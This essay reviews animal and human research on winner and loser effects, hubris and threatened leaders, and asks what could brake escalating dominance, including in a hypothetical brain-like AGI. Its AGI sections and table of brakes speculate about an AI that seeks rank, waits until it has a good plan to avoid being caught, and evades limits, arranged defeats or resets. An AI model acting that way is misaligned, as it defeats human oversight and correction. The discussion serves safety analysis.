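# Defeat, term limits and rotation as brakes on escalating dominance, in people and in humanlike AI

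## How success feeds dominance and what might interrupt it

An animal that wins a fight often becomes more willing to start another and more likely to win it. People show something similar. In a political or military leader, the pattern can last for years, with victory bringing confidence and power that lead to larger ventures, until something stops it. Biologists have studied the pattern in fish, insects and mice, and psychiatrists have studied it in heads of government. What could stop it has lately become a question for artificial agents too, because some proposals would give them motives like human ones.

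Napoleon Bonaparte is the familiar example of success feeding ambition. As a very young officer, he reportedly thought that a general of artillery was the summit of human greatness. In April 1796, aged 26 and commanding his first whole campaign, he forced the Kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia out of its war with France within a few weeks. In May his troops stormed the bridge at Lodi, in northern Italy. The battle was small and the Austrian army escaped, but World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Lodi* traces his "first spark of high ambition" to it, and PBS's *About Napoleon* quotes him on it: "From that moment," he said, "I foresaw what I might be." He was emperor eight years later, and in 1812 he invaded Russia. The psychiatrist Jean-Paul Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, puts that campaign's dead at 400,000 to 500,000 soldiers and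 counts it as a notorious example of hubris.

The story is a little too neat. Napoleon wrote and edited much of his own legend, and Selin (2024), in *What was Napoleon's goal?*, warns that he often gave his aims a consistency, after the fact, that they may not have had at the time. Goodlad, in *Lodi and Arcola*, supplies a motive: from 1796 on, Napoleon projected the image of a successful warlord because it helped him in revolutionary politics. So the remark about Lodi may be an honest memory of what a victory did to a young general, or it may be publicity. The outward half of the story is on firmer ground. He mostly won, the wins brought him more men and more authority, and the ventures got bigger. (His Egyptian expedition of 1798 went badly, and he took power in Paris the next year anyway.)

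### The loop, step by step

Winning may raise an agent's *dominance drive*, the motivation to gain and keep rank or control over others, or its *self-estimate*, its belief about how likely it is to win or to be right. Either way, the agent then enters more contests, and riskier ones. When it wins those, it gains resources, so it enters the next contest both stronger and more confident, and the cycle repeats.

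Biologists call it the *winner effect* when a past victory raises an animal's chance of winning or entering its next contest, and the *loser effect* when a past defeat lowers that chance. An animal that wins twice may simply be strong, so experimenters rig the first fight by pairing the animal with a much weaker or much stronger opponent, then watch how it does in later contests. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* (2025) surveys this work before turning to human players, and reports that loser effects typically last longer than winner effects, which is mildly encouraging for the use of defeat as a brake on dominance.

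*Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* (2026), a study of hissing cockroaches, describes the two main hypotheses for the winner effect, in which winning one fight helps an animal win the next. On the self-assessment hypothesis, the winner rates its own fighting ability more highly after a win. On the social-cue hypothesis, the winner gives off a signal, and rivals who detect it hold back. The paper also cites an experiment on crickets in which drugs that block the receptors for octopamine, a signalling chemical in insects, eliminated the winner effect. In crickets, then, at least part of the effect seems to come from a change in the winner rather than in its rivals.

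Experiments on mice also support this. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* (Choi, Jeong and Koo, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers changed the strength of signals reaching the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Strengthening the signals raised a mouse's rank and weakening them lowered it, though the researchers had not altered its muscles. It is much harder to say whether the mice that rose wanted rank more or only thought their chances were better, and the same difficulty arises with people.

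Some of the most direct evidence that winning leads to picking more fights comes from fish. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* reports 480 staged contests, sixty in each of eight treatments. Fish that had lost a fight the day before were less likely than recent winners to open with a threatening gill display or an attack. But the previous day's result had a larger effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won a month earlier. An old victory may therefore weaken the effect of a recent defeat. If the same holds for other animals, one loss will do little to restrain habitual winners, the individuals that brakes on dominance are meant for.

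*Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?* (2024) examines the role of risk. The experimenters put male mosquitofish in a safe starting area at some distance from females. When a larger male stood in between, previous winners were more likely than previous losers to set out and to reach the females. The experimenters found no such difference when only a juvenile, or no fish at all, was in the way. So the earlier fights seem to have changed the males' readiness to face a dangerous rival, but not their interest in females. The gap between winners and losers had not detectably closed a week later. Comparing winners with losers does not by itself show whether the winners grew bolder or the losers grew timid, and the loop requires winners to grow at least somewhat bolder. The 480-contest study did find both effects, among the fish that had lost a month before.

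In human conflict, an inflated estimate of one's own strength can itself lead to fighting. Political scientists have long puzzled over why states go to war when both sides could avoid the losses by striking a bargain that reflected their relative power. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which describes a computer simulation of war among many interacting states, examines one old answer, overconfidence. A state that overrates its chances expects to lose less and gain more from war than it will, so it fights where it could have settled. In the simulation, overconfidence had advantages. If the simulation is right, overconfident states will not reliably suffer for their error, so events alone can't be counted on to restrain them.

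Winning also brings resources. Dominant animals readily secure food and mates, as Choi and colleagues note, while subordinates tend to avoid competing with them. A ruler gains armies, taxes and appointments. Some of a repeat winner's confidence is therefore justified, because he really is stronger than he was. That confidence becomes a problem when he meets an equal. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* models animals that learn from their fights within a group, and this learning alone produces winner effects at the top and stronger loser effects lower down. When the modellers matched the survivors with strangers of equal fighting ability, the top-ranked animals took the most damage, because both they and their new opponents were prepared to fight hard.

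By 2008, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a neurologist, was calling the human version of this loop *hubris syndrome*, and in 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed criteria for diagnosing it. The syndrome is a proposed personality change, marked by grandiosity and recklessness, that appears after someone gains substantial power. *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Owen and Davidson had in mind conditions of overwhelming success, years in office and minimal constraint. Selten requires that the traits emerge or sharply increase after the power or the success, which distinguishes the syndrome from a lifelong narcissistic personality. The psychiatric classification systems did not include it when Selten wrote, and he concedes that the people who might have it are very unlikely to take part in research.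 I would use the term to describe where the loop can take a person, but not rely on it as an explanation.

### Drive, self-estimate and opportunity

A *brake* is anything that slows or reverses the growth of dominance after success. It can lower the agent's drive or self-estimate, or it can reduce the agent's *opportunity*, meaning the power, resources and position that let the agent act on its drive. Opportunity can easily change without a change in drive or self-estimate, and vice versa.

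In April 1814, with enemy armies in Paris, Napoleon abdicated, and the victors sent him to Elba, a small island off the coast of Tuscany. He had lost nearly all his opportunity to dominate, but he seems to have kept the drive, because within a year he escaped, landed in France and took back the throne. After Waterloo the British sent him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, where he dictated memoirs which, Selin writes, showed his actions and intentions in the best possible light. The memoirs are poor evidence of what he privately believed, but they hardly suggest that defeat had humbled him. As far as anyone can tell, the second exile kept him from power because St Helena was remote and guarded.

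Owen (2008), in *Hubris syndrome*, takes a more hopeful view of lost power in general, writing that the symptoms usually abate when the person no longer exercises power. If so, removal from office reduces the leader's drive or self-estimate as well as the opportunity, and a former leader becomes safer with time. If not, safety depends entirely on keeping the leader out of power. An observer cannot easily tell which is true until the leader has another chance at power, because someone who wants power but has no means to take it behaves much like someone who no longer wants it.

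We also need to separate an agent's drive to dominate from its estimate of its own strength. An agent with a strong drive and a lowered self-estimate will avoid contests it now expects to lose. It may seem reformed when it is only waiting, looking for allies or turning to weaker victims. An agent with a weak drive is the harmless one of the two, even with a high self-estimate.

### Why the question arises for a humanlike AGI

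Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the whole range of intelligent behaviour. *Brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical kind whose learning and motivation would work like the human brain's. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do what earns it reward. The human reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, evolved. Programmers would write the AGI's reward function and could put anything they liked in it. Byrnes regards brain-like AGI as a profoundly different class of algorithm from today's large language models, whose abilities he attributes overwhelmingly to imitation.

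Programmers might borrow from the social drives that make people kind and law-abiding. Byrnes explores this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), and would leave out status-seeking, bloodlust and the urge to pick fights. But on his account, the wish for approval that leads people to follow norms also makes them want to seem impressive. It may be hard to keep the norm-following without the desire to impress.

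Ambitious people live among others, most of whom can resist, gossip, vote or form a coalition, and few people go through life without losing. An AGI that acquired some appetite for rank might rarely lose to anyone if it were more capable than everyone around it. Byrnes debates a version of this worry with himself, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist holds that the desire for approval can make people of comparable power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but that it would fail for an agent nobody could catch. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who held a lot of power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed pretty sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some good motives could withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. I think one example is weak support for the optimist, though it does count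 against the idea that power corrupts everyone.

Defeat taught Napoleon, or could have taught him, that he had overrated himself. But an AGI that expects to win almost every contest might be right, so it would have no overconfidence for a defeat to correct. To restrain such an AGI, defeat would have to weaken its drive to dominate or leave it with a false belief about its own strength. Caution alone would not make a ruthless AGI much safer either. Byrnes writes that if it feared getting caught, it would simply wait until it had a really good plan.

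### The candidate brakes

Six brakes deserve a look. Each has its own test, because each acts on something different.

| Brake | What it should lower | What would count as working |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in an ordinary contest | Self-estimate, perhaps drive | The loser enters fewer or less risky contests, against new opponents as well as the one that beat it, and the change lasts |
| Loss of office | Opportunity; on Owen's view, the grandiosity too | The former leader cannot act on the drive, or no longer has it when a chance to return comes up |
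| Term limits | Opportunity | The holder leaves on time and does not keep control through a successor. A *lifetime limit* bars any return once the permitted terms are over; a *consecutive limit* allows a return after a period out |
| *Rotation*: passing an office among several holders on a schedule | Opportunity, before much of it builds up | No holder stays long enough to turn the office into a personal power base |
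| *Arranged defeat*: a loss that others set up on purpose, whether or not the loser knows | Self-estimate or drive | The loser behaves differently in contests that nobody has arranged, even after learning of the arrangement |
| *Reset*: returning an artificial agent to an earlier saved state, which erases what it learned since | Whatever drive and self-estimate the agent acquired by learning | The growth in dominance disappears and does not come straight back when the agent resumes work |

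An agent that can foresee a brake may have reason to evade it, which complicates all six. A fish in a rigged contest can't do this, but a president nearing the end of a final term can, and a capable AGI presumably could too.

Even in fish and flies, though, losing does not always make an animal less aggressive. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that male olive fruit flies that had each lost two fights fought longer and more fiercely in the next one than males with no experience, and won more often. The effect lasted at least fifteen minutes. Researchers have rarely seen this in other species, so the olive fly may be an exception.

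## What losing does to dominant animals

To learn what defeat does to an animal that has ruled its group for some time and expects to go on doing so, an experimenter must make that animal lose to companions it normally beats. Staged fights between fish or flies don't test this. *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called forced loss, which makes a dominant mouse lose without injury. The mouse presumably doesn't know that its defeat is arranged.

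### Forcing the top mouse to lose

To rank four male mice that share a cage, the experimenter releases two at a time into opposite ends of a clear tube, 30 centimetres long and too narrow for them to pass each other. They meet in the middle and push, and the one that backs out loses. Once every pair has met, the experimenter ranks the mice from one to four by number of wins. Fan and colleagues counted a ranking as stable only if it held for at least four days in a row.

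The experimenters then rigged the contests by blocking the exit behind the subordinate, so that it could leave only by pushing forward and the top mouse eventually had to give way. Each top mouse lost ten times a day for four days to the three cagemates it used to beat. On the fifth day, the experimenters removed the block and ran ordinary contests. The former leaders now ranked at or near the bottom. They pushed less than before, resisted less and backed away more.

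Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same schedule of forty losses in a study of gut bacteria, *Perturbations in the microbiota-gut-brain axis shaped by social status loss*. They compared seven top mice that were forced to lose with seven that walked through the tube unopposed just as often. The unopposed mice kept first place, while the forced losers dropped in rank and showed the same retreating behaviour Fan's team had seen. The two groups did not differ in body weight or in how far they moved in an open arena, so the losers were not simply ill or sluggish.

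The procedure does not work on every mouse. In a larger set of 13, Yang and colleagues found that ten were demoted, one kept first place and two fell somewhere in between. They also gave seven top mice antibiotics for a week beforehand to kill off their gut bacteria. Only two of these mice were demoted and three kept first place, and on the later days the treated mice pushed back harder and for longer than untreated ones. The sample was small, and the difference in how many kept first place fell just short of statistical significance. Still, how much forty defeats affect a top mouse seems to depend on its physical condition.

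Forcing the leader to lose forty times also gives its cagemates forty forced wins, so its fall might come partly from a winner effect in them. Fan and colleagues checked this by matching the fallen leaders against mice from other cages, which had not had those easy wins. The fallen leaders won less often there too, while mice that had walked through the tube unopposed showed no such decline. So the losers themselves had changed, and the change carried over to opponents that had never beaten them.

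It also carried over to a different kind of contest. The team put each group of four into a cage with a floor at freezing point and a single heated nest, big enough for one mouse. Before forced loss, higher-ranking mice tended to hold the nest for longer. Afterwards, the fallen leaders spent less time in it. (The rivals here were the same cagemates that had just won forty times, so this result is less clean than the one with strangers.)

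### Why an unexpected defeat does more

Losing alone did not produce all of these effects. Fan and colleagues ran a comparison group, called natural loss, of mice that had reason to expect defeat. Some were bottom-ranked. Others led their own cages but had already lost to three stronger leaders from other cages, three times a day for at least four days. Mice in this group then lost forty times, as the forced-loss mice did, but to opponents that usually beat them. They developed none of the depression-like behaviour that appeared after forced loss.

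After their early losses to the three stronger mice, the leaders in that comparison group tended to retreat when they met those three again, but they went on beating their own cagemates. This matters for the idea of defeat as a brake, because they seem to have learned whom to avoid without becoming less dominant at home. Similarly, a ruler might lose to a neighbouring great power and go on bullying his own subjects as before.

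The proposed explanation is based on *reward prediction error*, the difference between the outcome an animal gets and the outcome it expected. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a mouse that expects to win nine contests in ten and then loses has an error of 0 − 0.9, or −0.9, while a mouse that expects to win one in ten has an error of only −0.1 from the same defeat. This expectation is the animal's self-estimate. If the animal moves its self-estimate some fraction of the way towards each result, each further loss will produce a smaller error.

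The *lateral habenula*, a small structure deep in the brain, seems to carry this kind of signal. *Total Recall* reviews work on monkeys showing that its neurons fire when an expected reward fails to arrive and fall silent when an unexpected one does. Fan and colleagues recorded its activity through an optical fibre while their mice competed. During forced losses, activity rose when a former subordinate pushed the leader, and again when the leader left the tube beaten. In natural losses, activity did not rise during pushing and rose much less at the exit.

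Over the four days, the response to being pushed faded, as it should if the mouse was coming to expect it, but the response at the exit did not. Under a simple prediction-error model, both would shrink together, so the account is incomplete. Fan and colleagues suggest that the moment of defeat remains just as unpleasant over four days. That may be right, but then that part of the signal reflects something other than surprise.

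In this account, the habenula acts through dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward and motivation. Dodis, Choi and Flanigan (2025) write in *The lateral habenula as a master regulator* that the habenula inhibits dopamine release mostly indirectly, by exciting a relay that quiets the dopamine neurons. Less dopamine would then reduce activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where more activity favours winning, and the mouse would give up sooner.

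When Fan and colleagues used light to activate the habenula in the middle of a contest, high-ranking mice retreated and lost to opponents they had been beating. In a separate recording, activating the habenula inhibited nearly half of the presumed excitatory neurons they measured in the prefrontal cortex. They did not measure the dopamine step in between, but inferred it because the habenula has no direct connection to that part of the cortex and dopamine neurons are a plausible link. Dodis and colleagues point out that the habenula also acts on the brain's serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine systems, so one of these might be the link instead.

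Both forced-loss studies used only males, which might matter more than usual here. Dodis and colleagues cite work on rats in which stimulating the habenula suppressed dopamine neurons more strongly and for longer in males than in females.

If surprise makes defeat harmful, defeat should affect habitual winners most. Some of the evidence fits this. After losing to unfamiliar mice, higher-ranking mice avoided the chamber they were put in right after the loss more than lower-ranking mice did. Leaders that had been on top for longer also tended to show more depression-like behaviour after forced loss, though this was only a tendency. But in the 480 staged fish contests, an old victory seemed to soften the effect of a recent defeat. These findings may not conflict, because one lost fight is much milder than forty, and the fish experiments measured readiness to threaten and attack, whereas the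 mouse findings concern distress.

Hailan Hu, who supervised the mouse work, thinks the fragility of high-ranking mice may illustrate the need for "frustration education" (Medical Xpress, 2023). Some experience of losing might well make a later fall less painful. If so, it would also make a later defeat less effective as a brake, because an animal that half expects to lose gets a weaker signal when it does.

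### How long the effect lasts and what undoes it

Two weeks after their last forced loss, Fan's mice still floated motionless in a tank of water for longer than controls did, which the researchers take as a sign of despair. The researchers also describe the drop in rank as stable. In the studies described earlier, the effects of a fight lasted at least fifteen minutes in olive flies, a week in mosquitofish and a month in the fish from the 480 staged contests.

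These species shouldn't be ranked by how strongly defeat affects them, because the experiments measured different things. One counted threatening displays, another measured willingness to leave a safe area, and a third recorded places in a ranking of four. Several of the durations are also minimums, because testing stopped before the effect had ended. Loser effects typically outlast winner effects, but one that would otherwise last a long time can fade quickly once the animal starts winning again.

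Winning again seems to reverse some effects of defeat in mice. Fan and colleagues made the dorsal part of the medial prefrontal cortex sensitive to light in formerly dominant mice, then stimulated it during tube contests until each mouse had won ten times. Most regained their rank, and those that did also showed less depression-like behaviour. Mice without the light-sensitive protein stayed at the bottom. So did mice that had the protein but received the stimulation in their home cage, without an opponent, so stimulation alone was not enough.

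Ten wins could reverse forty losses when a laser helped produce the wins. It is unknown whether ordinary wins would work as fast, and Fan and colleagues call for a more natural method. In an undisturbed cage, a fallen leader may rarely win because it retreats early. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which losing raises activity in the habenula, which makes further losses more likely. The effects of a defeat may therefore last partly because the animal wins nothing afterwards. A beaten animal that could find weaker opponents might recover much sooner.

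Fallen leaders can also begin to recover without arranged victories. In mice, one injection of ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, reduced former leaders' depression-like behaviour within an hour. By the next day they were pushing more and retreating less, and had regained part of their rank. The drug did not raise the rank of mice that had always been at the bottom. Forced loss had probably suppressed the former leaders' competitiveness but left much of it intact.

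According to *The neural basis of mouse social hierarchies* (Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, 2025), one type of brain cell, the cholinergic interneuron, takes part in the loser effect in mice but not in the winner effect. If winning and losing affect the brain through partly separate mechanisms, a defeat might only mask the effects of earlier victories for a time, rather than erase them.

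### Less dominant, or less motivated altogether?

In the tube test, a mouse that no longer wants rank looks the same as one that expects to lose or one that has lost interest in most things.

Forced loss did more than make the mice less competitive. Besides floating for longer, the fallen leaders showed a weaker preference for sugar water over plain water, in a test that each mouse takes alone, with no rival or rank involved. They also spent more time sitting by themselves in their home cages. Forty forced losses reduced the pleasure the mice took in sugar, whereas the mosquitofish that lost seemed wary only of dangerous rivals.

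According to one evolutionary theory, the social competition hypothesis, the low mood itself acts as a brake. It keeps an animal that has lost its position from picking more fights it would lose, when the animal would do better to accept the result. Fan and colleagues present their results as support for this theory, and the ketamine experiment fits it, since treating the mood restored some of the animals' willingness to fight.

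The most informative experiment counts against the theory's stronger forms. When researchers silenced the habenula with light throughout the forced losses, the mice showed much less depression-like behaviour afterwards but still fell in rank in their cage. Blocking only the pathway into the habenula from the lateral hypothalamus, the region that seems to supply the error signal, had the same result. An active habenula is enough to make a dominant mouse lose, but a dominant mouse can also fall in rank without the habenula's full involvement and without most of the depression-like behaviour.

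In that case, the mouse probably falls in rank because it has lost to its cagemates forty times, has lowered its estimate of itself, and now expects to lose to them. The experiment can't quite prove this, because the cagemates had also learned to expect victory, and the published account of the silenced mice describes only their rank among their cagemates. Testing them against strangers would provide stronger evidence.

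Low mood can reduce dominance without any defeat. In *Astrocyte-derived dominance winning reverses chronic stress-induced depressive behaviors*, Noh, Oh and colleagues (2024) physically restrained mice over three weeks in which the mice had no contests. Compared with unstressed mice, the restrained mice showed depression-like behaviour and won fewer tube contests. An observer who saw only the contests might have mistaken the effects of stress for taming.

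The same team then stimulated astrocytes, a type of support cell, in the prefrontal cortex. Within a day the stressed mice were beating unstressed ones, although the stimulation alone had not improved their scores on the mood tests. So a mouse can compete hard while it still shows signs of depression. Those signs also seemed to fade after a run of wins, but the evidence for this is weaker. The stressed mice's scores before and after winning did not differ significantly, and Noh and colleagues relied on an algorithm that classified all twelve as normal after winning.

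These experiments suggest that forced loss lowers a leader's estimate of itself and, through a partly separate mechanism, its general motivation. None isolates a fall in the drive to dominate. Showing that would require a fallen leader that still liked sugar and still expected to win, but had stopped competing for the warm nest. Making an animal generally listless is a crude way to restrain it, and can be cruel. Fan and colleagues cite observations of domestic hens, published in 1922, in which low-ranking birds seemed only mildly depressed, while top birds that lost their position sank into a life-threatening state.

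## How people react to defeat and to the threat of losing power

After a defeat, some people withdraw and others want a rematch, so defeating someone in order to restrain him may instead provoke him to try again. People can also see a loss coming, which the mice in the rigged tube contests presumably could not, so a leader may start defending his position before he is defeated.

### Close defeats in tennis

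Biologists arrange an animal's first fight so that its own ability does not decide the result. Lionel Page and John Coates (2017) could not arrange professional tennis matches this way, so they looked for ones that luck had largely decided. They used the tie-break, the short game that decides a set when the players have won six games each. A player has to win it by at least two points.

Suppose two players of nearly equal rank reach a tie-break and one wins by two points. A gust of wind or a bad bounce could have reversed the result. Over many such tie-breaks, winners and losers should have about the same average skill, form and tiredness, so any gap between them in the next set must come mostly from having won or lost. After one-sided sets, a gap could simply reflect skill, because the winners are usually better players.

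According to *Tennis, testosterone and the winner effect* (2017), an article about the work in ANZ bank's online magazine, bluenotes, the analysis started with hundreds of thousands of professional matches and kept only those between evenly ranked opponents in similar form in which the first set ended in a two-point tie-break. Among men, the winner of that set was 60 per cent more likely to go on to win. This figure only makes sense for the second set, because if every set were a coin toss, the first-set winner would take a best-of-three match three times in four without any winner effect. If it means odds of 1.6 to 1, the first-set winner had about a 62 per cent chance of winning the second set.

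That is a large gap between equals but, as with the mosquitofish, it could come from bolder winners as easily as from discouraged losers. The players' incentives also differ. In a best-of-three match, the player ahead needs one more set and his opponent needs two, so the opponent might sensibly save his energy without having lost confidence. He also can't skip the second set without giving up the match, so the study measures how well a loser competes when he can't easily leave. A brake on dominance, however, is supposed to make people enter fewer contests, or less risky ones.

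Some other evidence does suggest that people change their estimate of themselves. The journalist Sarah Wells describes a project that combined chess and tennis records with hypothetical and staged competitions. Players facing an opponent on a winning run tended to doubt themselves, though attitudes such as self-affirmation (roughly, reminding oneself of one's worth) could counter this. If self-affirmation can counter such self-doubt, a person with a high opinion of himself may not stay discouraged for long.

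The women's matches showed no such link between one set and the next. ANZ bluenotes connects this with women's much lower testosterone, but the hormone evidence only weakly supports this explanation.

### Testosterone after winning and losing

Psychologists have often explained winner and loser effects in people with the *biosocial model of status*, in which testosterone rises after a victory and falls after a defeat. The model grew out of research on male rhesus monkeys. ANZ bluenotes puts the rise in winners at tenfold, with a matching fall in losers. The real changes in people are far smaller.

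Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, pooled 60 comparisons of winners with losers, covering more than 2,500 people. On average, winners' testosterone rose by 0.20 standard deviations more than losers' did (D = 0.20).

| Contests | Comparisons | D (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.31) |
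| Men | 44 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.34) |
| Women | 16 | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.38) |
| Outside the laboratory | 27 | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| In the laboratory | 33 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Decided by the competitors | 36 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.52) |
| Rigged by the experimenters | 23 | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

Winners' testosterone rose by about 8 per cent on average. Losers' fell by less than 1 per cent, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero, so losing did not seem to lower testosterone. If the hormone drives dominance at all, these results give more reason to worry that winning increases dominance than to expect losing to reduce it.

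The interval for women includes zero, but that does not show that women differ from men. When Geniole and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the women's figure rose to 0.22, close to the men's, though the interval still barely included zero. So the tennis result for women may have little to do with how their hormones respond to winning.

The last row matters most for anyone planning to arrange defeats, because rigged contests produced almost no difference. Most of those contests took place in laboratories, where participants may not have cared much about the result, so the effect of rigging can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the setting. An arranged defeat might work better if the person had a lot at stake. The pooled figures also depended on how long the contest lasted and on when the researchers took the first sample.

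In two older experiments, reported in *Winning, losing, mood, and testosterone* (1992), male students won or lost five dollars purely by chance, and the winners ended up with higher testosterone than the losers. But when Geniole and colleagues calculated how much each group's testosterone had changed, the difference between the groups was close to zero in the first experiment and about 0.26 in the second.

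This literature is shaky. A typical laboratory study of men had only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size the pooled results suggest, yet the literature contained more positive findings than such weak studies should produce. An earlier review of 12 comparisons, from 2006, found the reverse pattern, with a clear difference in laboratory contests and almost none in sport. *Steroid hormones and psychological responses to soccer matches*, a meta-analysis of one sport, finds a larger response in winners. But *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* reports no general difference. It found that testosterone rose in men who won as individuals and fell in men who won as teams, while women not using hormonal contraception showed the opposite pattern.

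### Who wants a rematch

An average for all losers could hide a difference between those whose testosterone rises and those whose testosterone falls. Mehta and Josephs (2006), in *Testosterone change after losing predicts the decision to compete again*, tested whether the two groups behave differently. They rigged a contest between men, measured testosterone in their saliva, and then let each man choose between competing again and doing something non-competitive. Losers whose testosterone had risen were more likely to compete again than losers whose testosterone had fallen. Among winners, the change in testosterone was unrelated to their choice.

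This result comes from a small sample, which Geniole and colleagues list as 27 losers and 23 winners. The researchers also didn't alter anyone's testosterone, so the change may have caused the choice or merely accompanied whatever led to it, such as anger or the belief that the loss was a fluke. UT News' *Changes in Men's Testosterone Levels Predict Competitiveness After a Loss* (2006) suggests that the stress of losing may set off chemical changes that lower testosterone. If so, a man who finds losing very stressful would be less likely to want a rematch.

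Later studies support some link between testosterone and competing again, but they are not close replications of the original study. Carré and McCormick (2008) found, as summarised by Carré, Putnam and McCormick (2009), that testosterone changes during a competition and participants' aggressive behaviour predicted whether they later chose a new competitive task. Castro, Edwards and colleagues, in *Testosterone reactivity to competition and competitive endurance in men and women*, examined effort during a contest instead of the choice of a rematch. Among women, they found a link between testosterone and effort only in those who had competed in pairs and lost. Links that appear in different subgroups in different studies could reflect a real but complicated effect, or they could be partly chance.

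A person's ordinary level of testosterone seems to predict how much winning or losing affects their willingness to repeat a task. In *The Social Endocrinology of Dominance*, Mehta, Jones and Josephs ran a laboratory competition for women. Those with high testosterone chose to repeat the task if they had won and to avoid it if they had lost, while the choices of women with low testosterone did not depend on the result. Mehta (2015) takes such findings to mean that high testosterone goes with a stronger drive for status and therefore with stronger reactions to gaining or losing it. If so, the people with the strongest drive may be the quickest to retreat from a task they have just lost. That doesn't mean they have given up on status, because someone who wants to come first has good reason to drop a game they are bad at and look for one they can win.

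The *status instability hypothesis* predicts that testosterone will rise in people who lose narrowly and fall in those who lose clearly. A narrow loser might feel that the ranking is still open and prepare to fight again, while a clear loser accepts it. *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* found no such pattern across its participants. Closeness mattered only among people who had started with high cortisol, a stress hormone. In that group the clearest difference was among winners, whose testosterone fell after a narrow win compared with a clear one. The study therefore gives a designer no basis for preferring a narrow defeat to a clear one.

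Sometimes losers react more strongly than winners. In *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity*, testosterone rose in the men who lost and did not change in the men who won. *Threat perception and familiarity moderate the androgen response to competition in women* reports a similar rise in women who lost, and these women also found the result more threatening than the winners did. Geniole and colleagues left the women's result out of their average because it was so extreme. Both studies are too small to overturn the pooled figures, but they fit the idea that some people respond to defeat by preparing to compete again.

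### Leaders who might lose their position

A threat to someone's power can change their behaviour even if they are never defeated. Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on leaders whose interests conflicted with their groups'. Maner and Case (2016), in *Dominance and Prestige*, describe how the experiments worked.

Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about two motives. Dominance motivation is the wish for authority and control, measured by agreement with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people." Prestige motivation is the wish for respect and admiration. The experimenters then put some participants in charge of a group, with power to direct the others, evaluate them and share out rewards. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that the roles might change depending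 on how everyone performed. In a third condition, all members had equal authority.

In two of the experiments, the experimenter casually mentioned that one group member was especially good at the coming task. A leader who wanted the group to do well would have used that person's skill, but leaders high in dominance motivation whose position was insecure had the skilled member time the others with a stopwatch instead of working on a puzzle. When the group had one person too many, these leaders tended to send the skilled member away and keep someone the experimenter had described as inept. In another experiment, the leaders had clues that would help the group, and the same kind of leader withheld most of the best ones.

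Most leaders did not act in this self-serving way. Those high in dominance motivation acted in the group's interest when their position was secure, and those high in prestige motivation did so even when it was not. The self-serving behaviour also disappeared when the group faced a rival group. An outside opponent may therefore protect subordinates from their leader, though it also gives an ambitious leader another group to fight.

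Follow-up work found subtler tactics. In one experiment, participants placed two chairs at a workstation, one for themselves and one for a skilled subordinate. Maner and Case report that insecure, dominance-motivated leaders put the chairs about five inches apart, compared with about 25 inches when nobody was in charge. *On keeping your enemies close* attributes this to a wish to monitor the person who threatened them, and finds the effect only when the leader's power was unstable and no rival group was present. In other experiments, such leaders restricted the messages a talented member could send to the rest of the group or put that member in a room alone, which made it harder for anyone to form an alliance against them.

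This counts against the threat of losing power as a brake on dominance. The threat did not stop these leaders from acting on their drive, and it gave them a reason to move against the people best able to replace them while they still had the chance. They were not necessarily overestimating themselves, since those who sat closest to a skilled subordinate worried most that he or she would outperform them.

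How leaders react probably depends on how they could lose power. These leaders were told that roles might change according to performance, so keeping a talented rival from performing was a sensible way to keep their position. The experiments did not test fixed terms, but a leader certain to leave on a set date would have less to gain from holding back a rival, unless he thought he could evade the limit, as some presidents have done.

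These studies also provide little evidence about people who feel secure in power for years. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. But leaders in these studies held power for a single session, over people they could reward with money or course credit, so secure leaders had little time to develop anything like hubris syndrome.

### Performance after a fall in status

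How much a person is harmed by losing status depends partly on how much status he had. One study in *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights*, by Jennifer Carson Marr and Stefan Thau (2014), used salary arbitration in American professional baseball, where the player and his club each propose a salary and an outside panel picks one. High-status players performed worse after losing status, while the performance of low-status players did not change.

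The baseball study alone leaves some doubt, because a star may reach arbitration after the best season of his career and would probably do somewhat worse the next year whatever the panel decided. But Marr and Thau also ran studies with university students. Quartz's *What CEOs can learn from a baseball player's career-ending move* reports that they concluded from all three studies that people at the top feel a setback as a greater threat to their sense of who they are, and then have trouble performing well. Similarly, forced loss in mice had a greater effect on the animals that expected to win.

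According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, losing power could start a vicious cycle in which poor performance after one fall leads to the next, mostly among people who did not earn their position by ability and effort. If that is right, defeat would weaken leaders who rose by bluff or manipulation more than leaders whose confidence rests on real skill.

A person who performs worse is less likely to win, so over time he has fewer opportunities to gain power, but he may want it just as much. For example, a general who loses standing at court and then fights badly may be just as eager for another campaign, even though he would put his own soldiers in more danger.

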